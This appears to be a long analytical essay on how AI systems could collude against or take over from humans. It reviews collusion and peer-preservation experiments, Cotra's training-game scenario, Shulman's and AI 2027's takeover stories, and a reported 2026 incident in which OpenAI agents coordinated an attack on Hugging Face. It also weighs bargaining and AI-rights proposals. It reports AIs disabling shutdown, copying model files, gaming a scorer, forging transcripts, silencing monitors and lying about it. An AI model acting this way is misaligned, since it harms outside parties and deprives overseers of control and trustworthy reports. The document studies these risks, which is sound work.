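Experiments suggest that current models will often cooperate in ways they shouldn't. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret advantage in two four-player games, one based on bluffing and the other on harvesting apples and cleaning a shared river. The advantage was either a private channel to a partner or secret strategic hints, and the models were told plainly that it was unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve accepted both kinds of offer at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offers were described neutrally, with no mention of unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and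 the hints about half the time, and Qwen accepted both more often than not.

The AIs' willingness to cheat is worrying, but cheating at a bluffing game is very different from attacking the people who run them. The instructions in the standard version also told the AIs to maximise their survival and points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100 per cent to 14 per cent, though the eight open-weight models (those that anyone can download) behaved as before.

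The experiment also shows how one AI's refusal can block a plot. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints under the standard instructions, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's proposed alliances formed. This modestly supports the idea that different AIs would obstruct each other's plots. Another copy of GPT-4.1 might have accepted.

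*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is closer to Shulman's worry about AIs that are supposed to police other AIs. The researchers gave eight models ordinary tasks that, if completed, would lead to another model being shut down. All eight sometimes acted to protect it. They deliberately made errors, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply, and sometimes tried to copy the other model's files to another server. The highest rate of such behaviour in any condition was 99 per cent. The models did this even for a peer they recognised as uncooperative, though more often for a cooperative one. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, said that the prompt didn't mention protecting other models.

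The eight models came from six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They all showed the same unrequested behaviour, which is some evidence that separate developers can produce similar dispositions without copying a single model. It doesn't show that the models share a goal that would lead them to revolt. They may have been imitating human loyalty to colleagues, which doesn't usually lead to revolt. But models that habitually protect other AIs would be poor guards against them, even if they had no wider goals.

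*PROVE* (2026) describes an incident outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other jointly broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It also describes how AIs can come to cooperate against a check without any attack or instruction to cheat. In its example, two AIs review each other's work under a rule to accept work only after reading its complete log. The log is too long to send, so following the rule means rejecting everything. When an AI rejects work that was in fact correct, it is told that it was wrong. This feedback keeps pushing both AIs to ignore the rule. Thousands of AI inspectors that received such feedback could all become unreliable without plotting anything.

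### How much people would have to hand over

Christiano's scenario requires so much automation that people could not recover from a correlated failure. The number of companies using AI is a poor measure of how near that point is. A company that lets AI write its emails can go back to writing them, and an air force that uses AI to plan missions still has pilots, who can refuse orders that look wrong. But a grid operator that has dismissed its engineers and thrown away the manuals can't quickly go back to running the grid by hand.

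By October 2026, armies were still made up mostly of people, so no state had the largely automated military that Shulman describes. It was therefore implausible that the AI systems deployed then could defeat humanity by turning against it together. This would become more plausible as people handed more of the economy and the military over to AI, which could happen quickly if Shulman is right about how fast AI could build robots.

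Governments could avoid reaching that point by keeping people in charge of weapons, power and communications. Christiano thinks people could hardly withstand such a failure without a large, explicit effort to reduce their dependence on automation, which might be very expensive. States that limited automation would also fall behind economically and militarily. Shulman agrees that rivalry between states is the main obstacle, but he told Patel that all the major powers have an obvious interest in an agreement because they would prefer AI not to overthrow them.

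Keeping people in some jobs would be much cheaper than keeping them in all of them. In the example of 1,000 systems, if people ran 401 without AI, the AIs could not reach 600, however alike they were. But those 401 would have to be able to work without the other 599. A human-run hospital, for example, would not be much of a safeguard if an AI ran its electricity supply.

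## Takeover that begins inside an AI developer

Even if a government kept people in charge of its weapons and power stations, AIs could take control of the company that made them. Several writers think a takeover is most likely to begin there. The company already owns the chips that trained the model, so it can run a vast number of copies months before any customer gets access. Those copies can help build the next model, and can write the software the company uses to train, test and monitor its AIs. Hostile copies could use this work to influence the goals of later AIs.

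Few outsiders would notice. Customers complain when a released product misbehaves, but internal deployment has no customers.

A takeover that starts inside the developer also solves a problem in Karnofsky's argument, where the largest AI populations would be hard to hide. If the company thinks its AIs are working properly, it will buy the chips, pay for the electricity and guard the building. But the AIs have to deceive the people who know most about them, on machines those people control.

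### Alex and Magma

The most detailed argument for this starting point is Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), which imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, and then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. Magma then gives it a huge variety of tasks, such as writing software, playing games and advising on business decisions. Alex receives a score, called reward, for how well it does, and training adjusts it to earn more. People decide much of the reward, but they sometimes use an automatic measure such as the score in a game.

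Magma wants Alex to do everything a human scientist could do at a desk with a computer, which is almost the same as being human-level in the sense used here.

Cotra assumes that Magma keeps improving its models past the point where they could defeat humanity, that this method of training is enough to get them there, and that Magma works hard to make Alex behave well day to day but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She doesn't claim that the first and third assumptions are true. She makes them because conversations about AI risk tend to turn into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, and she wants to know what would happen if people did very little.

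Magma punishes Alex for lying, stealing and breaking the law, until none of its tests can catch Alex doing any of these things. Cotra argues that this should not reassure anyone, because Alex would understand how its training works, including the predictable mistakes people make when they judge its work, much as an English literature student knows that a professor's politics affect the marks. People will sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood more than the truth, so Alex would do best by being honest when they would notice a lie and deceiving them when they wouldn't. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

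Alex does limited damage while Magma is in control. But Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on science and technology, and they change the world so quickly that people understand less and less of what they are rewarding. Eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing control of how it is rewarded and stopping anyone from taking that control back. Cotra thinks the same plan would serve almost any other goal Alex might have.

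If people caught Alex trying this and stopped it, Magma would presumably punish the attempt, which Cotra expects would make Alex more patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the punishment is equally likely to remove Alex's wish for control or to teach it to wait. Magma would have halved the danger, but it would see no more attempts in either case, so it couldn't tell which had happened.

Cotra's post is weak as an argument about human-level AI because it gives reasons to think that Alex would try to take over, but no independent reason to think it would succeed. She assumes that Alex's copies could together kill or subdue everyone, and that Magma did not stop before reaching that level of capability. The copies also make decades' worth of innovations within months, before they act. Each copy might be no better than a good scientist, but the world would by then contain technology that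 no human army has faced.

Cotra says her story is very unlikely to happen in exactly this form. She expects slower progress, a mixture of specialised models, and no clear line between training a model and using it. She thinks a more realistic story would reach the same conclusion unless it changed one of her three assumptions.

### Servers that send good news

Shulman's version focuses on the computers. He told Patel that by the time AIs are using robots to shoot people, they must already have done many things that training would have punished. Human control over them must therefore have failed earlier. That control consists of software, which AIs may help write and which runs on the same machines as they do.

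When Patel assumed that the AIs would first need to break out, Shulman replied that they are already connected to the Internet and that his scenario doesn't require them to leave. Giant data centres are few and easy to find, so AIs that have secretly taken over their own servers may do best to stay there. People would keep supplying them with everything they needed. The company would believe it had made its AIs safe, and governments would see progress against disease and a stronger military. Shulman thinks humanity could lose at this point, long before anything visibly goes wrong.

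The AIs would still be vulnerable, since someone could bomb their servers. The AIs could strike early, using the threats and theft described above, or wait while people built automated factories and armies for them.

Human-level AIs might manage the first step, because human employees and spies have sabotaged their own organisations' computers. The later steps in Shulman's scenario assume much more. By then, the AIs do most AI research and have biological skills at the extreme of human ability. In the version where they wait, robots multiply within months. If AI stayed at human level and factories grew at their usual pace, the AIs might have to keep up the deception for decades, through audits, staff changes and at least one replacement by a newer model.

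Shulman also supposes that every AI involved has been subverted. This is easier to believe of one company than of a whole economy, because a developer will probably use copies of its own best model for most of its work, and the scenario doesn't require rival firms' AIs to turn together. Shulman strongly favours government inspections, which might help, but he worries that officials would set the standard too low. If several companies were within months of each other in AI development, each would be tempted to accept a risk that its rivals were about to take anyway.

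### AI 2027

The best-known recent story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. They say they aimed for accurate prediction, but acknowledge that they described only one of many possible futures. The story is about a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

In the story, OpenBrain's models Agent-2 and Agent-3 do most of its research by the middle of 2027, which speeds up progress about tenfold. They help produce Agent-4, which Kokotajlo and Alexander describe as a superhuman AI researcher. According to a set of study notes, Knowt's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at fifty times human speed. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, about a twentieth of the thinking in Karnofsky's first population of 300 million copies, but they are much better at AI research than the copies Karnofsky imagined.

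TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises a story in which an AI called Agent-4 doesn't share its makers' aims. It lies about the results of research into how AI models work internally, and designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of humans. Researchers discover the deception and the public is outraged. But the evidence isn't conclusive and China is only months behind, so a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down.

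*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee votes six to four to carry on, and the new AI persuades people to use it throughout the government and the military. Once it has enough robots to manage without humans, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone. In the other ending, outside researchers join the project and change the model's design so that people can read its reasoning. They catch the misalignment and go on to build a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company leaders and officials. This ending avoids a takeover by a misaligned AI but leaves most people with little say in what happens next.

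The table compares how capable the AIs are in the three accounts.

| Account | Ability when the outcome is decided | Could the AIs finish at human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Each copy can do a scientist's desk work, and together they far exceed humanity | No, they transform technology first |
| Shulman | Good enough to subvert the developer's computers, and doing most AI research | Perhaps the hacking, but not the rest as he tells it |
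| *AI 2027* | Superhuman at AI research | No, a superintelligent successor wins |

In these scenarios, stronger AI completes the takeover, so none of them fully explains how human-level AI could defeat humanity. They do make the beginning easier to believe, because the AIs start with chips, electricity and access to important software.

Human-level AIs might still take the decisive step by ensuring that a later superintelligence shares their aims, but they would need to know how to do this. If people can't reliably build an AI that shares their aims, human-level AIs may be no better at it, and a successor with strange aims would be as bad for them as for us. AIs that understood this might prefer to tell their developers about the problem. *AI 2027* avoids this difficulty by making Agent-4 better than any human researcher, but people in the story still catch it lying.

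### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some of this happened at OpenAI, though the agents had a much smaller goal. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, copies of its models that work through long tasks by themselves, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by accident because the flaw couldn't be exploited.

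OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a shared company system. This led to an unauthorised message board and eventually to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what happened, two from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board in less than a week, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

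The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and his colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags.

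Hugging Face's investigators instead believed that an agent was looking for the benchmark's reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues' account is probably better, because they could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, while Hugging Face's investigators could see only what the agents did on the company's computers. The damage was fairly small. Hugging Face said the agents reached no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

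OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that an internal research model, similar in scale to its product GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the incident, and that the agents were running with reduced safeguards. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. In its longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, which suggests the attack was preventable. It also supports the worry about developers, because OpenAI was using weaker safeguards on an internal model than on the models it sold.

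Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks a flaw in the scoring was probably one reason for the cheating. Cotra's 2022 post had imagined Magma giving Alex a much lower reward for winning a game by cheating than for losing honestly. Knox and two co-authors found that OpenAI's test instead gave an agent that couldn't solve its task the same failing mark whether it admitted this or OpenAI caught it cheating, as Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports. Cheating therefore couldn't lower the score of an agent with an impossible task.

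### What the agents could do together

Arguments that rely on the number of AI copies assume that the copies can coordinate, and the break-in is the best evidence so far that they can do so without instructions. The agents divided up the work, built shared tools, and agreed on words for vetoing a plan or telling others to stop. One agent, which gave itself a name beginning with PHASEONE, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that began with one of PHASEONE's assignments. Together, the agents reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

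Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent acting as recruiter looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. Sotala thought this kind of behaviour might let copies escape Olson's problem, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will take the risk.

But the agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. Many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the flag by illegitimate means, and one recruiter made this point to a potential volunteer. A rebel who risks his life gives up much more.

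The rate of participation is more worrying. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. At least one agent refused. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes a passage in which an agent decides that another agent's activity is malicious and that it will not take part.

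Those 533 were not typical of all the agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so if there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent ever used the board. Most of the others presumably never found it, and we don't know how many would have joined if they had. The danger came from similar agents with the same problem meeting in one place. This fits the idea that copies with a shared disposition tend to act alike, although reading each other's messages would also have encouraged them to agree.

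The agents duplicated work, and their arrangements sometimes broke down into conflict. By July 13 they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Early on July 12, a large fraction of them had stopped running at about the same time, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified, and the attack dwindled. The investigators did not know why so many had stopped. A group of 700 is also only about the size of a medium-sized company, so the incident provides little evidence about whether hundreds of millions of agents could work as one force.

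### How close it came to a takeover

Cotra, who had been one of the investigators, gave her own opinion a few days later in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compares the break-in to the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. Relative to that cheating, she says, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in which AIs would take over the AI company first.

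She expects that by about the end of February 2027, the best agents will probably be capable of a "rogue deployment", in which copies run secretly inside the company for a long time. These copies might recruit newer models into their group as the company built them, try to make those models share the group's interests, and weaken the systems that could expose the group. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could come to control the company. If governments and armies depended on the company's AI by then, the group could seize power by force.

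Her account fills in the early steps of Shulman's story. Her "50 per cent" is an impression, though, since there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. It is easier to accept as a claim about what agents are willing to do, because the number that cooperated, the length of their projects and their readiness to falsify records had all increased sharply. The takeover she describes would still require agents that can stay hidden from a company looking for them, and armies that can't function without their AI.

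According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR's report on the risks from leading AI models found that agents could secretly start limited rogue deployments, but that these did not survive a thorough investigation. In July the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. They learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and Wijk and colleagues found clear cases of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The false entries the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was always to trick the automatic scorer. But people rely on the same transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

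One reader of Cotra's post listed ways that AIs might take over, including a sudden robot coup, a pathogen and nuclear weapons, and thought that most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra was predicting only the rogue deployment within that time. A third suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and hiding information or influencing the evaluator happened to help.

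That third reading is probably right about July, but breaking into other computers to pass a test is still power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. The incident was containable because the test ended. Agents whose goals lasted for years would have a reason to keep what they had taken, but nothing in the July transcripts shows that any of the agents had such goals. The investigators were not asked to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

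Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not persuaded that the attack on his company pointed towards catastrophe. In November he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal estimate, and that the investigation did not estimate the risk of future disasters. The same caution applies to Cotra's figure.

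### What outsiders can see

The July incident also tested the claim that few people outside a developer would know if something went wrong inside it. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, but OpenAI's records contained earlier signs. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's August report says the behaviour emerged in its research systems in May, more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

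Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. OpenAI showed them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to see more data. But OpenAI chose the dates they could study, which excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. They could not run the internal model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The three of them could not read all the material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They also acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings.

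Later disclosures suggest that July was not an isolated case. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had told state investigators it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of these incidents by then. The larger number doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told NPR, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have. If the state's numbers are right, the public had heard of about a third of the cases at OpenAI, and outsiders can't make the same comparison for the other companies.

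Unlike Magma, OpenAI decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems, and it suspended training of its most advanced systems that autumn, according to Financiarul. This counts against Cotra's assumption that companies will keep racing whatever happens. OpenAI also says in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it now monitors everything Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their written reasoning, and that a model must pass an alignment test before staff can use it.

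The new monitoring has also had problems. California says that on September 20 an agent escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened the systems that monitor them. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol silenced security alerts on October 3 because it had decided that an instruction not to send messages covered them too. Three days later, an Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied it.

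Shulman's scenario begins with AIs that tamper with their own supervision, but neither of these cases looks like part of a plan. OpenAI says that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. It has no satisfying explanation for this, and is testing whether its models tend to look for excuses to avoid monitoring. Even harmless mistakes of this kind could help a hostile AI, because the more often agents disable their monitors by accident, the harder it will be to recognise one that does it on purpose.

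## Whether AIs would prefer trade to conquest

A group of AIs that had escaped its monitors and agreed on its aims would still have to decide whether to fight. A war would wreck power stations and data centres that the AIs wanted for themselves, and they might lose. If they lived among laws, contracts and markets, they could buy what they wanted instead. Hundreds of millions of AIs doing skilled work could become rich without hurting anybody. Most people and countries do the same, working for money and buying oil rather than taking them by force.

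Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed the bigger picture, and asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. People would want friends there, cheap goods, employers who valued their skills, and protection from theft and violence. Few would choose by looking up how the inhabitants answered a survey about values. Hanson thinks we should judge robots the same way, and needn't care much what they want if they get it mainly through voluntary exchange, under a law that both sides accept.

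As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson would like them to be as capable as possible, because that makes them better trading partners. Once they are far ahead of us, we would have little to sell. He compares our position then to that of someone choosing a country to retire to, who lives on savings and mainly needs the locals to respect property. He thinks this arrangement could last if the robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves.

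That condition is hard to guarantee. Pensioners are fairly safe because a government that seized their savings would frighten everyone else who has savings. Robots could avoid frightening each other by agreeing on a rule that protected only robots' property. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from Indigenous people.

### Why fighting is wasteful

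Political scientists have long found war puzzling because it destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If both sides could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on a similar division at the start and avoid the losses from fighting. James Fearon set out a standard version of this puzzle in 1995. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to AIs with roughly human abilities in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025).

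Suppose that everything humans and AIs might fight over is worth 1 in total. The AIs would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost the AIs 0.1 and humans 0.2. These numbers are invented. The value of a war to each side is:

AIs: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

Humans: 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

War is worth an expected 0.5 to the AIs and 0.2 to humans, so both prefer to war any split that gives the AIs between 0.5 and 0.8 of the total. The width of this range, 0.3, equals the total cost of fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. In general, if the AIs win with probability *p* and the war costs them *a* and humans *h*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *h*.

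This is a stronger objection to Karnofsky than the claim that the AIs might lose, because the AIs in the example should settle even though they would probably win.

But wars do happen, often because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AIs thought their chance was 0.8, they would demand at least 0.7. If humans thought the AIs' chance was only 0.4, they would offer at most 0.6, and there would be no deal. With these costs, this happens whenever the AIs' estimate of their own chance is more than 0.3 above the humans' estimate. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought a war like this before, and AIs may analyse information very differently from people. The economists Baliga and Sjöström write in *Causes of War* (2024) that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance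 of power.

AIs would also find it dangerous to correct people who underestimated them. To bargain, they would have to convince people that they could do serious damage if they fought, and a company that believed this would probably try to shut them down. Trade unions don't face this risk when they threaten to strike, because employers can't shut down their members.

Someone would also have to negotiate for the AIs and make them keep the agreement. Goldstein suggests that AIs could vote online, pool money and eventually run their own police forces. He adds that they wouldn't need a government to fight, since poorly coordinated AIs could still wage a guerrilla war. The AIs may therefore need more organisation to make peace than to fight. One AI that refused a treaty could break it, and people might not be able to tell whether the others had approved of the breach.

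### When the balance shifts

So far the AIs' chance of winning has stayed the same. Karnofsky expects the number of AIs to grow very quickly, which would presumably raise their chance of winning. Suppose it will rise from 0.6 to 0.95 while the costs of war stay the same.

| | AIs' chance is 0.6 | AIs' chance is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war to the AIs | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Value of war to humans | 0.2 | −0.15 |
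| Shares for the AIs that both sides prefer to war | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Most that humans could get in a deal | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Once the AIs are strong, humans can expect at most 0.15, whereas fighting now is worth 0.2 to them, so humans may strike first even if the AIs have done nothing wrong. The AIs could promise to accept 0.7 forever, and both sides would gain if the AIs kept that promise. But the AIs would have a reason to break it once they were strong, and nobody could stop them. Robert Powell, another political scientist, described war as a commitment problem of this kind in 2006. In this example, humans have a reason to strike first if they expect the AIs' chance of winning to rise by more than 0.3, the total loss from fighting.

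*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a law review article that Goldstein wrote with the law professor Peter Salib, lists the Peloponnesian War and the First World War as conflicts that such fears arguably caused.

Whether humans would do better to wait or attack depends heavily on how quickly the AIs become strong. Humans own nearly everything now, so they would lose nothing until then. If they kept the whole prize until that point and 0.15 of it afterwards, waiting would be better than attacking unless the period before the change accounted for less than about 6 per cent of the prize's total value. People who care mostly about their own lifetimes would usually wait, even if the change was only ten years away. Someone who cares about humanity's next million years might count those ten years as almost nothing and want to attack immediately.

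In practice, humans don't decide as a single player. The companies that own the AIs would be making money from them and would probably argue that the AIs were safe. This makes a first strike by humans less likely, but it also makes people more likely to do nothing while the AIs grow stronger. AIs that feared a strike would have a reason to hide their growth or to attack before they were ready.

### Small contracts instead of a peace treaty

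Salib and Goldstein think the law could reduce this danger. When their paper first appeared in 2024, Barnett, who criticized Kokotajlo's conquistador examples, recommended it on the EA Forum and said it matched many of his thoughts about AI governance.

The law currently treats AI systems as property, so their owners can delete or retrain them at will. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The owner therefore has a strong incentive to replace it, and a misaligned AI has a strong incentive to resist. The threat of punishment does little to deter the AI, because it already expects to lose everything.

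The paper represents this as a game between humans and AIs, in which each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. The first number in each cell below is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

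If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that different payoffs would produce a different game and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

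A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if the AIs broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. A legal right not to be deleted might not help either, because respecting it would cost humans money and the AIs would doubt that people would keep paying. Such a right also works only for some payoffs. If a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but humans can't give the AIs enough to keep them peaceful without ending up worse off than if they left the AIs alone.

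The proposal is to give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side cheated, a court could make it pay. In the paper's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

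A player who expects the other to attack still does better by attacking. The new game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as it trusts the other to cooperate too. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs rights early, while they are weak, so that they have less reason to fear an attack. People could force weak AIs to work for nothing, so paying them would be costly and therefore a more convincing sign of good faith.

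The calculation ignores the fact that people, and perhaps AIs, value future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just require more trades, but that isn't always true. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, the value of trading for ever is

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

Trading is worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack only if *d*, the discount factor from one trade to the next, is above 0.9994. This means the value of future trades must fall by less than about 20 per cent a year if trades are daily, and by less than 1 per cent if they are monthly. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it in a year could earn only 1,095 from daily trades, so it would do better to attack if it thought humans weren't about to attack. The comparison may also undervalue trade. If both sides kept the 3,000 they would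 get by ignoring each other, 667 trades would be enough to beat a surprise attack, without discounting.

A more serious problem is that the game treats peace as a stream of income and conquest as a single payment, but a victorious AI would still have the factories and could build more. Trade is better for the AIs than conquest only if they gain more from working with us than from using our share of the world's resources themselves, after subtracting their losses in the war.

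Salib and Goldstein cite several studies linking trade with peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being important trading partners. In all of these cases, neither group could have replaced the other's workers with copies of its own members.

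### What people would have to sell

Karnofsky's AIs have no bodies, so at first they would need people to repair power lines, install servers and carry out laboratory work. Robots might eventually do all of this better. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might still want to hire people then, because of comparative advantage.

They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing her own taxes would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty. An AI could hire people for the same reason. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might be better than any human at maintaining servers but still pay people to do it, so that it could spend more of its computing power on primes.

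Alice hires Betty because Alice can't be in two places at once. An AI can copy itself, so it would be short of chips or electricity instead of time. Salib and Goldstein say it is crucial which of the two is scarce. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips gains by paying people to do work that would otherwise use them. But people do need energy, so an AI that is short of it might do better to seize the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark".

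One suggestion is that a very capable AI could escape an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, after which the supply of chips would be the limit. But an AI with plenty of electricity would presumably build more chips until electricity became scarce again.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a wage they can live on. Suppose that a day of human work saves an AI ten hours of chip time. If an hour of chip time is worth $30 to the AI, it will pay up to $300 for the day's work. If chips become so plentiful that an hour is worth 30 cents, it will pay at most $3. Both sides still gain from the trade, but the worker can't afford to eat. Horses could still pull carts after lorries were invented, but there are far fewer working horses now because their work rarely pays for their feed.

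Comparative advantage explains why two parties can gain by trading rather than not trading, but it doesn't show that trading is better than stealing. If a solar farm on some land would be worth more to an AI than everything it could buy from the people living there, the AI would gain by removing them, unless it would lose too much in doing so.

Salib and Goldstein accept most of this. They say trade will stop protecting us if our work becomes worthless to AIs, and claim only that this might take much longer than people expect. People who owned land or shares could live on those instead, as in Hanson's retirement example, but they would depend on the AIs to respect their property even after they had nothing else to sell.

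History gives little reassurance that AIs would prefer trade to conquest. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. Many were wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, and trade suffered. The country would have been richer if the Inquisition had left the merchants alone, but the Inquisition profited from its seizures, and the king could do little to stop it.

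### Would property rights help AIs win?

AIs with property rights could buy the headquarters that Karnofsky's AIs have to obtain through human helpers, and the police would protect it from intruders. These AIs could also keep the money they earned, which Grace expects would otherwise go to their owners. AIs with rights might therefore get legally what Karnofsky thinks they would have to get by deception.

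Salib and Goldstein respond by dividing AIs into three groups. Weak AIs are easy to control, so a little money would not make them dangerous. Very powerful AIs could defeat us with almost no losses, so rights wouldn't restrain them. Rights would affect only the AIs in between, which they describe as roughly human-level with a wide margin on both sides. In Salib and Goldstein's model, these AIs will almost certainly fight us if they have no rights, so giving them rights can at worst delay the war. They admit that delay could be disastrous if the AIs used the time to become far more powerful.

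The claim that war is almost certain without rights comes from the payoffs in the first game. Someone who thinks that developers could keep human-level AIs under control, or that most AIs wouldn't mind being replaced, has good reason to reject that claim. On that view, giving AIs rights could create a new danger.

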